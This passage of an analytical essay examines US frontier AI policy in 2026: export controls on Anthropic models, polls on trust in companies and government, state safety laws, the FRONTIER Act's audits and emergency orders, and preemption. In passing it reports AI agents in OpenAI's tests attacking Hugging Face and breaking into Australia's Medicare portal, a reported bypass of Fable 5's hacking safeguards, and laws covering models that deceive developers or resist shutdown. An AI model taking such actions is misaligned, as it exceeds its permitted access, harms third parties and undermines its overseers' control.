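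The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found only one substantive difference between this order and the one Trump had refused to sign in May. This order allows up to 30 days of early access, while the earlier one allowed 90. Thirty days is longer than the 20 in the AEF-1 standard and much longer than the four that SecureBio got for Astra, but a developer can offer less time or none.

The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release, but critics cited by the Internet Governance Project called the arrangement voluntary in name only. They said the government could retaliate against a company that declined, as Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon suggested, and that business customers might refuse a model the government had not reviewed. They also objected that the tests were secret, with no written standards and no way to appeal. Lawyers writing for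 Mondaq also expected the framework to become nearly mandatory in practice.

Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since it makes the tests harder to game. The lack of an appeal would matter little if the review really had no consequences. But when officials act on a secret result, the developer may lose sales without learning what it has to fix. As is standard for executive orders, the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, though a law could have done so.

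### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. The Internet Governance Project says this was exactly what Trump had promised not to do. The promise in Trump's order was narrower. He wrote that nothing in one section authorised a licence requirement, but another section left agencies' existing legal authority untouched. That authority included export controls, so the disclaimer protected developers less than it seemed to.

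Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some hacking-related tasks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, including some of Anthropic's employees.

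On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The suspension had lasted 18 days and ended before the voluntary framework was due on 1 August.

By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and so delay a general release, the German broadcaster DW reports. The government had published no criteria for deciding when the risk was low enough to end the delay. After the events in June, OpenAI had good reason to think that if it refused, the government might issue an order.

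The July attack on Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, suggests that officials were right to be cautious about the model's hacking ability. But limiting which customers could use it did not affect OpenAI's own tests, where the attack began.

The order on Fable 5 is harder to judge. If the bypass would have let criminals find serious weaknesses in hospital software, an 18-day suspension may have been worth the disruption. If it worked only on minor tasks, or worked just as well on rival models that stayed on sale, the order did little good. The government has not published enough evidence to show which is true. It acted faster than the EU has so far, but that counts in its favor only if the decision was right.

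### Whether a statute would restrain officials

Sceptics of government read these cases as a warning against giving it more power. Officials punished a critic and suspended a product without publishing their reasons, and they made requests that companies could hardly refuse. An agency that could veto any release would give the next administration more power to do the same. Buterin's worry that the centre of a system of control is a source of risk applies here, especially when the government is also a major customer for the models it judges.

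Supporters of public institutions draw the opposite conclusion. None of the laws used against Anthropic was written to judge the safety of AI models, so none gave officials a standard for doing so. They argue that a law written for the purpose could require published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and a prompt appeal. Anthropic took this position during the June suspension, saying in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process.

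The Pentagon case supports that view in part. Lin compared Hegseth's actions with the definition and required steps in Section 3252 and found that he had ignored both. But Anthropic lost when it argued more generally, without relying on a particular statute, that the president had no legal authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. The company's constitutional rights to free speech and fair procedure also protected it.

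FASCSA shows that a statute alone is not enough. It also required officials to give notice before excluding a supplier, but the appeals court excused them from doing so because of the urgency of war. The courts' timing mattered too. Lin suspended the designation before her in late March, within about three weeks, but the appeals court declined in April to suspend the other one and did not rule on it until almost seven months after Hegseth had acted. A company with less money than Anthropic might have given in by then.

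Export control law offers even less protection, because Congress has exempted decisions under it from most of the court review that applies to other agencies' actions. Anthropic regained its models by negotiating, and no judge examined the evidence.

A law to restrain officials should therefore go beyond a general duty to be reasonable and define the danger narrowly enough that a company's opinions can't count as one. It could allow emergency orders, as some bills in Congress propose, but have them expire after perhaps 14 days unless a judge reviews the evidence and agrees to extend them. The agency that tests models should also be separate from the officials who buy them. Developers show CAISI their models voluntarily, and CAISI belongs to the department that suspended Fable 5 over a reported weakness. Developers may share less if they expect candid disclosure to lead to a ban, so fear that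 officials will misuse their power can also make government less able to oversee AI.

Officials determined to punish a critic may break even a good law. Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions on social media before the paperwork was finished. Even so, Anthropic was able to challenge both designations in court, and it has won one of the two cases so far.

### A record that could settle it

No American agency yet has legal power over frontier models, so nobody can compare these predictions with an agency's record. If Congress created such an agency, its speed would be easiest to measure. The agency could publish how many days each decision took and how often it missed its deadline.

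Accuracy is harder to measure, since the agency will rarely learn what a blocked model would have done. Researchers could plant dangerous flaws in some of a set of test models and give the agency the whole set without saying which are flawed. If the agency found 18 of 20 flaws and wrongly flagged 2 of 20 sound models, a developer would have some reason to respect its judgment. If it found only 8 flaws, more legal power would do little for safety. UK AISI and the EU AI Office could take the same test now, which would show how much UK AISI's larger staff improves its accuracy.

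Reversals on appeal would provide evidence about misuse, but only slowly. If the agency issued five emergency orders in a year and courts overturned one, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying reversal rate would run from 0.5% to 72%. A low reversal rate might also mean that judges were deferring to officials, as the appeals court did in Anthropic's case, or that companies found it cheaper to settle. The agency would also have to report orders it withdrew after negotiations, since the Fable 5 order would otherwise never appear in its record.

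The most revealing measure may be whether the government treated companies equally. A public table of every developer's test results, delays and orders would show whether companies that had criticized the president waited longer than others with similar results. The government could start with the June order by letting vetted researchers from several organizations try the reported bypass on Fable 5 and on rival models released around the same time. If the bypass worked just as well on the rival models, the Commerce Department would have to explain why it stopped only Anthropic.

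## Whom founders, experts and the public trust

Until an American agency has such a record, people will judge the idea of an agency partly by what they already think of governments and companies. The essays about two coastal cultures imply that people who build technology view governments and companies differently from everyone else, but they rely mostly on anecdotes. Surveys allow a better test of that claim.

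### What founders wanted in 2017

In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed people who had founded or led technology companies. In February 2017 they contacted 4,245 of them, drawn at random from the industry database Crunchbase. They got 691 replies and analysed the 603 from US citizens and residents. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

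Respondents were asked whether the government should tightly regulate business and whether it should tax the wealthy to fund social programmes, and chose one of four combinations of answers. Among founders, 60.1% wanted the taxes without the tight regulation, compared with 34.7% of Democratic donors and 20.9% of Republican donors. Most Democratic donors wanted both, and most Republican donors wanted neither. On more specific questions, 82% of founders supported universal health care even if it raised taxes, and the same share thought the government should make it easier to fire workers.

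The researchers tested whether self-interest explained founders' preference for light regulation. They asked half the respondents whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Almost all founders thought the increases were fair (93% and 96%), while most Democrats and most Republicans in the public thought the florists' increase was unfair. Founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas. In a later survey at Stanford, 57% of computer science students chose the founders' combination of taxes and light regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. The students did not yet have companies to protect, though some may have expected to have them later.

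This supports part of the Silicon Valley stereotype. Founders were wary of regulators, but they were not hostile to government in general. Only 23.5% agreed that government should do nothing beyond defence and policing, a smaller share than among Democrats in the public. They also preferred public programmes run by private organizations, which suggests they might prefer licensed private auditors to a new agency, though nobody asked them about that choice.

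The study is much weaker evidence about frontier AI. The researchers took their names from a 2013 list, which predates OpenAI and Anthropic, and their questions about technology covered things like drones, self-driving cars and Uber. A founder could object to regulating Uber like a taxi company and still want the government to license a model that might help someone make a pathogen. The industry's politics have also changed. Three-quarters of these founders supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 8.8% supported Trump, but some of the best-known technology investors have since joined or funded Trump's side. Founders are also a small part of the industry, and the study did not cover the engineers and safety researchers they employ.

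### AI experts and the public

The best comparison of experts with the public comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers or spoken at AI conferences.

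Experts were far more hopeful about the technology, with 56% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But the two groups had similar doubts when Pew asked how much confidence they had in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly" and in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports how another 5,119 adults answered both questions in February 2026, and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the results by party.

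| Share with little or no confidence | In companies | In government |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2024 | 55% | 53% |
| All adults, 2024 | 59% | 62% |
| All adults, 2026 | 59% | 67% |
| Republicans, 2024 | 60% | 70% |
| Republicans, 2026 | 53% | 61% |
| Democrats, 2024 | 59% | 54% |
| Democrats, 2026 | 65% | 74% |

McClain and colleagues found that experts in industry and at universities had similar confidence in government, although the two-coast picture implies that industry experts should trust it less. The two groups differed over companies, which 60% of university experts and 39% of industry experts doubted. Working in industry may make people trust it, or people who distrust it may stay at universities. The survey covers only the experts who chose to reply, and few of them may have worked at a frontier developer.

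Trust in government regulation depends more on party than on profession. Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. The share of Democrats with little confidence in government regulation rose by 20 percentage points, while the same share among Republicans fell by 9. The change seems to have come quickly. In a Pew survey from March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI (cited in The Next Web, 2026).

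General alarm about AI barely changed, so it can't explain this. In August 2024, 51% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults the same question in June 2026, the figure was 52%. Many people were probably judging the administration in office. Still, most people in both parties lacked confidence in government regulation under both presidents, so a change of president would not fix the problem.

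Pew collected all these figures before the attack on Hugging Face. Carnegie California (2025) found that Californians, who live closest to the companies, were anxious and uncertain about AI's effects even earlier.

### Support for mandatory testing

Most Americans want the government to require safety tests, whatever they think of its ability to regulate. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 71% of 1,007 likely voters supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it. Support was 72% among both Democrats and Republicans. The institute surveyed them on 10 and 11 June 2026 through online panels that people choose to join, a less reliable method than Pew's random selection of home addresses. A later poll, reported in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), also found that a vast majority wanted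 to require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks.

The size of the majority depends heavily on the question. A week after the institute's survey, the polling company Verasight (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults. The table combines results from both surveys.

| What people supported or believed | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government should have authority to block any AI system "deemed risky" | 81% | Verasight |
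| Mandatory standards are better than no regulation | 78% | AI Policy Institute |
| Safety testing before release should be mandatory | 71% | AI Policy Institute |
| Government review should be required, not voluntary | 65% | AI Policy Institute |
| Government should lead on safety standards, not companies | 62% | AI Policy Institute |
| Government should have the final say on safety standards, not companies | 49% | Verasight |
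| The US government is better than leading developers at judging whether a model is safe | 30% | Verasight |

The 81% is hard to interpret because "deemed risky" does not specify who would make that judgment, and it is easy to agree that someone should block a risky product. The 78% is not much more informative, since the alternative left users responsible for any illegal activity and put no duties on developers. Even the White House wants more than that. The most useful result for the current dispute is the 65% to 22% preference for required over voluntary review, because voluntary review is closest to the White House's own approach. Voters under 35 were less sure, with 50% preferring required review.

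The alternatives a survey offers can also make a policy look popular or unpopular. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory standards. Voters may have been consistent, ranking standards first, a ban second and no regulation last, but a campaigner could truthfully quote either number.

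Some respondents may support almost anything that restrains AI companies. In Verasight's survey, 69% wanted to make AI firms transfer half their stock to a public fund, a far more drastic step than a safety test. Questions that mention a drawback might produce smaller majorities. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the country must develop AI faster than China. The government can't easily do both unless China slows down too.

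### Distrust of both, and a wish for government to act

These results suggest that many people distrust both companies and government but want government to act anyway, though the published percentages don't quite prove it. In Pew's 2026 survey, 67% had little or no confidence in government and 59% had little or none in companies, so at least 26% doubted both (67 + 59 − 100). If 71% of the same people would also support mandatory testing, the 29% who wouldn't could still include that entire 26%. It would be surprising if nobody held all three views, but finding out how many do would require asking the same people all three questions.

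One likely explanation is that people distrust the government because they expect it to do too little. In 2024, about six in ten adults and 56% of experts were more worried about too little regulation than too much. A university expert told Pew that members of Congress "don't understand it at all" and doubted they could recruit enough people who do, but still thought regulation was very important.

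Others may want government to act but dislike the people running it. In an AP-NORC poll shortly before the midterms, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

People may also want two checks because they would not rely on either one alone. Suppose a developer would mistakenly release 30% of unsafe models, and an agency would mistakenly approve 30% of them. If their mistakes are independent and either can stop a release, only 9% of unsafe models would reach the public (0.3 × 0.3). But if each would also wrongly hold back 20% of safe models, together they would hold back 36% (1 − 0.8^2). Wanting two checks would explain why 81% of Verasight's respondents wanted the government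 to be able to block a release although only 30% trusted its judgment more than the developers'. Respondents to CBS's September survey likewise thought companies and government should share responsibility.

These explanations suggest different remedies. People who expect too little regulation might gain confidence once Congress passed a law, while those who distrust the current administration might want an agency that the president can't easily control. People who want two checks would need the agency to do its own tests, because an agency that relied on the developer's results would repeat any mistakes in them. A pollster could separate these groups by randomly varying who does the testing in the survey question: the current administration, an independent agency or a licensed private auditor. "Mandatory testing" covers all three, so its popularity suggests that people don't want developers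 to police themselves, but not that they favour a public agency over private auditors.

### The vote on data centres

Americans voted on AI issues in the November 2026 midterms, though mostly on data centres. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit poll. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one in their community. Most voters also thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed local data centres. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres.

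This does not show support for testing frontier models. In the August survey behind the TPM article, 65% of 1,000 adults opposed building data centres locally. When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. More respondents may share that distrust, since people often give just the first reason that occurs to them. But someone who votes against a data centre because of its water use has expressed no view on who should check a model for hacking ability.

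### Consent and competence

Supporters of regulation often cite such polls to argue that oversight will not last without public consent. In *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI*, Trooper Sanders (2026) writes that the public will not trust AI until it is assured that AI is safe and can hold its makers to account. He thinks AI will fail commercially without that trust, and that states are best placed to earn it because they already oversee things like building codes and hospitals. Voters seem willing to let states regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% would bar states from doing so, while 50% would allow it until Congress acts and another 20% would allow it indefinitely.

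The argument also applies to the White House accord, which the president and six executives agreed to without a vote in Congress. A later president could drop it just as easily, and supporters of the other party have little reason to defend it. A law with broad support is harder to abandon because legislators who repeal it may lose votes.

Sceptics reply that popularity is no evidence of competence, and some poll results support them. In the same survey, 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI, but the question left out how it would work, and researchers have not solved reliable shutdown. Limits on local data centres are popular too, but they would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. An agency that followed public opinion closely might also assign its limited staff to problems that worry experts less. In 2024, 56% of the public were highly concerned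 about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of experts.

That is a strong argument against letting polls choose the tests, but it does not justify leaving the decision to experts. How much risk to accept is partly a question of values, which expertise can't settle. Experts also disagree about whom to trust, so a government that defers to them still has to choose which ones. For example, the shares of university and industry researchers who distrust companies differ by 21 percentage points.

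A regulator can also gain expertise and public support at different times. Frances Kelsey had already held back thalidomide at the FDA when public outcry over the drug helped Congress strengthen the law. An AI agency might have public support before it has the expertise, since most voters already want testing but few trust the government's judgment. If it lacked the staff to do the tests well, it could lose the support that led to its creation after its first serious mistake.

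## How the disagreement shapes laws and bills

Legislators have acted before any regulator has earned the public's confidence. Three states have passed frontier safety laws, and members of Congress have proposed several more. These laws and bills differ on who sets the standard, who checks compliance and who can compel companies to comply. Approaches to these questions have changed considerably since California's first attempt in 2024.

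### From SB 1047 to three state laws

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. From 2026, a private auditor would have checked compliance every year. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to stop a dangerous release. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or more for repeat violations. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a 10% fine would be about $14 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations.

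Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although a small specialized model could be just as dangerous, and warned of a "false sense of security". The objection is fair, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. The bigger change was that SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's compulsory audits, shutdown requirement and ban on dangerous releases.

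California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Developers still set their own standards, as they do under self-policing, but the state can now punish them for breaking those standards.

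New York took a similar path. In 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal before she signed. The final law resembles SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

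These laws have hardly been tested. Only California's was in force during the incidents of 2026, and it treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, might have applied, but the developer first judges whether its own incident qualifies. The state therefore has a weak basis for a fine, and in his September order Newsom asked officials to consider a broader definition.

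### Who owes what under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill sorts developers into three tiers based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

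- Every developer above 10^26 operations would publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government, and hire an auditor every year to check that it had followed the framework.
- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also hire a federally licensed IVO to judge whether its precautions were good enough.

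*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, says about five companies would be in the top tier. It praises the bill for covering labs with no revenue, which an earlier draft exempted. But a lab must have both revenue and spending to be in the upper tiers, so one that spent $10 billion before selling anything would still not need a framework or an audit.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules. This official could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models that need less computing power.

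Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organization (IVO) would judge precautions by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Under Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets, the government could instead cap the probability of disaster, and a cap of 0.1% would keep this model off the market however useful it was. People who argue from consent also object that the Act's test allows benefits to one group to justify danger to another.

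### Auditors and incident reports

A developer could follow a weak framework and still pass the annual audit, so the IVO's assessment is meant to catch weak frameworks. At least every six months, the IVO would send its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw the findings. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its repairs, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether they were adequate.

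The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, though the bill doesn't require them to happen at random. The developer would still choose its own IVO. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the developer had ignored the IVO's warning about the problem.

Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only over a death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. A hospital group that lost $2 billion because an IVO had lied about its tests would get nothing from the IVO. With this immunity, IVOs would not avoid the most dangerous subjects for fear of being sued, but the immunity could have excluded IVOs that lie.

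Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts any loss of control of a model as an incident, whether or not it hurts anyone. OpenAI knew by 12 August that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, so a report would have been due by 15 August if the breach counted as a loss of control, a term the bill doesn't define. But the report would have gone to the Under Secretary in confidence, and the bill would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia any sooner.

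A developer that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. Refusing an IVO for a year would cost up to $365 million, or 1.8% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales. Delaying an incident report by a month would cost at most about $30 million, which some companies might pay to keep bad news quiet before selling shares.

### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest provision would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover training and internal use as well as release, so it could have applied to the tests that led to the July attack.

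1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary, who must show adequate evidence for the order, then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on fresh findings.
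4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

These steps would address some of the complaints about the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the Secretary would have to give reasons and say what would end the restriction. But the person who issued the order would also rule on the first appeal, and courts generally could not review a provisional order. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. That exception might not cover a company that accused the Secretary of punishing it for its opinions, and the company would then have to wait for court review until the order became final. A suspension as short as Fable 5's would probably end before any judge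 looked at the evidence.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop an administration from using export controls to avoid the written findings and deadlines the procedure requires. But an official who claimed a smaller danger could still use export controls, with fewer limits than the bill imposes for an imminent catastrophic risk.

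Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves the decision to release a dangerous model with a developer that has a strong incentive to release it, but credits the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment. The government would bear the burden of proof, as in the EU.

### From the June draft to the November rewrite

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months. CAISI would have received $300 million over three years to oversee the system. During those three years, the draft would have barred states from regulating how companies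 build AI models. Both the federal duties and the freeze on state law would then have expired unless Congress renewed them.

The freeze drew most of the opposition. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected it, and progressive groups in Trahan's home state called a three-year pause dangerous, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Trahan replied that the plan reshaped state power without removing it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it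 do more harm than good as written.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and split it into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, and their protections for children. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. The clause would also block California from requiring audits by its own IVOs, a requirement Newsom's experts proposed.

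This preemption is narrower than June's, but it never expires. It also covers more developers than the federal rules would, because section 9 applies to anyone who builds an AI model. For example, a developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the bill, and no state could require it to disclose catastrophic risks either.

The timing creates a second gap, because the ban on state rules would take effect immediately while developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, AVERI, the institute that Brundage runs, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to stand until their federal replacements were ready. The wait for IVO assessments could be much longer, because developers would not need one until a year after the Under Secretary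 licensed the first IVO, and the bill sets no deadline for granting a licence. An administration that preferred self-policing could leave every application pending while the state audit laws stayed blocked.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version with floor preemption, which would let stronger state laws survive. It would also require more incident reports and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. As of 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text of the new version, according to Broadband Breakfast.

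### Rival answers in Congress

Other members of Congress would rely on different institutions. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Texas Democrat Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public. The bill defines superintelligence by abilities that include, according to Crowell & Moring, speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Models already showed the first two in 2026. The bill would therefore ban some existing models if any one ability met the definition, but if a model needed all of them, the ban might not apply until it was too late.

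Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. This power is more limited than the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, because officials could use it only after the harm had occurred. But the two bills could work together, since an order to stop is useful only if the developer can carry it out.

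Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposes the SAFE AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would lead a process to test and verify models. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and includes CAISI. Of these proposals, Warner's relies most on technical expertise inside government. The bill would also ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls, which would require an exception for researchers who look for jailbreaks so that developers can fix them.

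In the table, a dash marks a point that Crowell & Moring's summary leaves open.

| Law or bill | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who pays the checker | Penalty | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, under a duty of reasonable care | A private auditor, yearly | The developer | Up to 10% of training compute cost, more for repeats | A court, at the attorney general's request |
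| SB 53 (California) | The developer, in a published framework | No outside checker required | Not applicable | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The developer, in a published framework | A state office | The office's budget | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer, in a published framework | A private auditor, yearly from 2028 | The developer | Civil fines | None |
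| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Congress and the Commerce Department | A private auditor, plus a licensed IVO for the largest developers | The developer | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | The Commerce Secretary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, then a new agency | The new agency | — | — | The ban itself |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Congress | — | — | — | The Homeland Security Secretary, after a catastrophic incident |
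| SAFE AI Act (Warner) | NIST | A process led by NIST | — | — | — |

No state law in force or due to take effect can stop a release, although the California and New York legislatures both voted for such a power. Legislators have agreed much more easily on requiring developers to publish information. Where the law requires an outside audit, the developer hires the auditor, unlike in the Gujarat trial.

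### Preemption as a dispute over whom to trust

A preemption clause determines whether the federal government or the states do each of the three jobs. Under section 9(b), states would lose the power to set standards for frontier developers and to choose who checks those developers, but would keep some power to compel compliance. A state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue over violations, though a suit by the US attorney general would pause the state's case.

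Supporters of preemption have tried several ways to block state AI laws. The provision that the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 would have frozen those laws for 10 years without replacing them with federal rules. That November, Trump and House Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt also failed.

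Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order itself displaced no state law, since that takes a statute or a court ruling. But pressure can lead a state to change its law without either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

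The White House also intervened in a Republican state. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required developers of popular chatbots that children might use to have a child protection plan. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Local issues may have decided the primary, but defying the White House on AI clearly didn't stop him from winning. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

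Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, makes the industry's case for a single set of rules. He warns that states could define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws already require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it (Keith). Small companies may leave a state when compliance becomes too difficult. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption.

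This argument is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety. Small companies don't train models above 10^26 operations, and the three state laws that Trahan's office named are very similar. A developer with 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York can comply with both laws by reporting within 72 hours. It would have to choose between state laws only if their rules contradicted each other, and a federal law could override those rules without removing the rest.

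State legislators reply that Congress has not yet passed anything to replace their laws. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act, warning that companies would use the freeze in court to challenge other state measures. Fiefia, who signed the letter, said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he also said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and his own bill and section 9(b) mainly address those risks. His position is consistent if states act only until Congress does.

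People who think governments write bad technical rules see every additional legislature as another chance for a mistake, while those who fear that industry will capture Washington see the states as a backup. The power to leave IVO applications pending gives the second group a specific reason to want that backup. Floor preemption favours them because it would keep strong state laws in force even if the federal law were weak.

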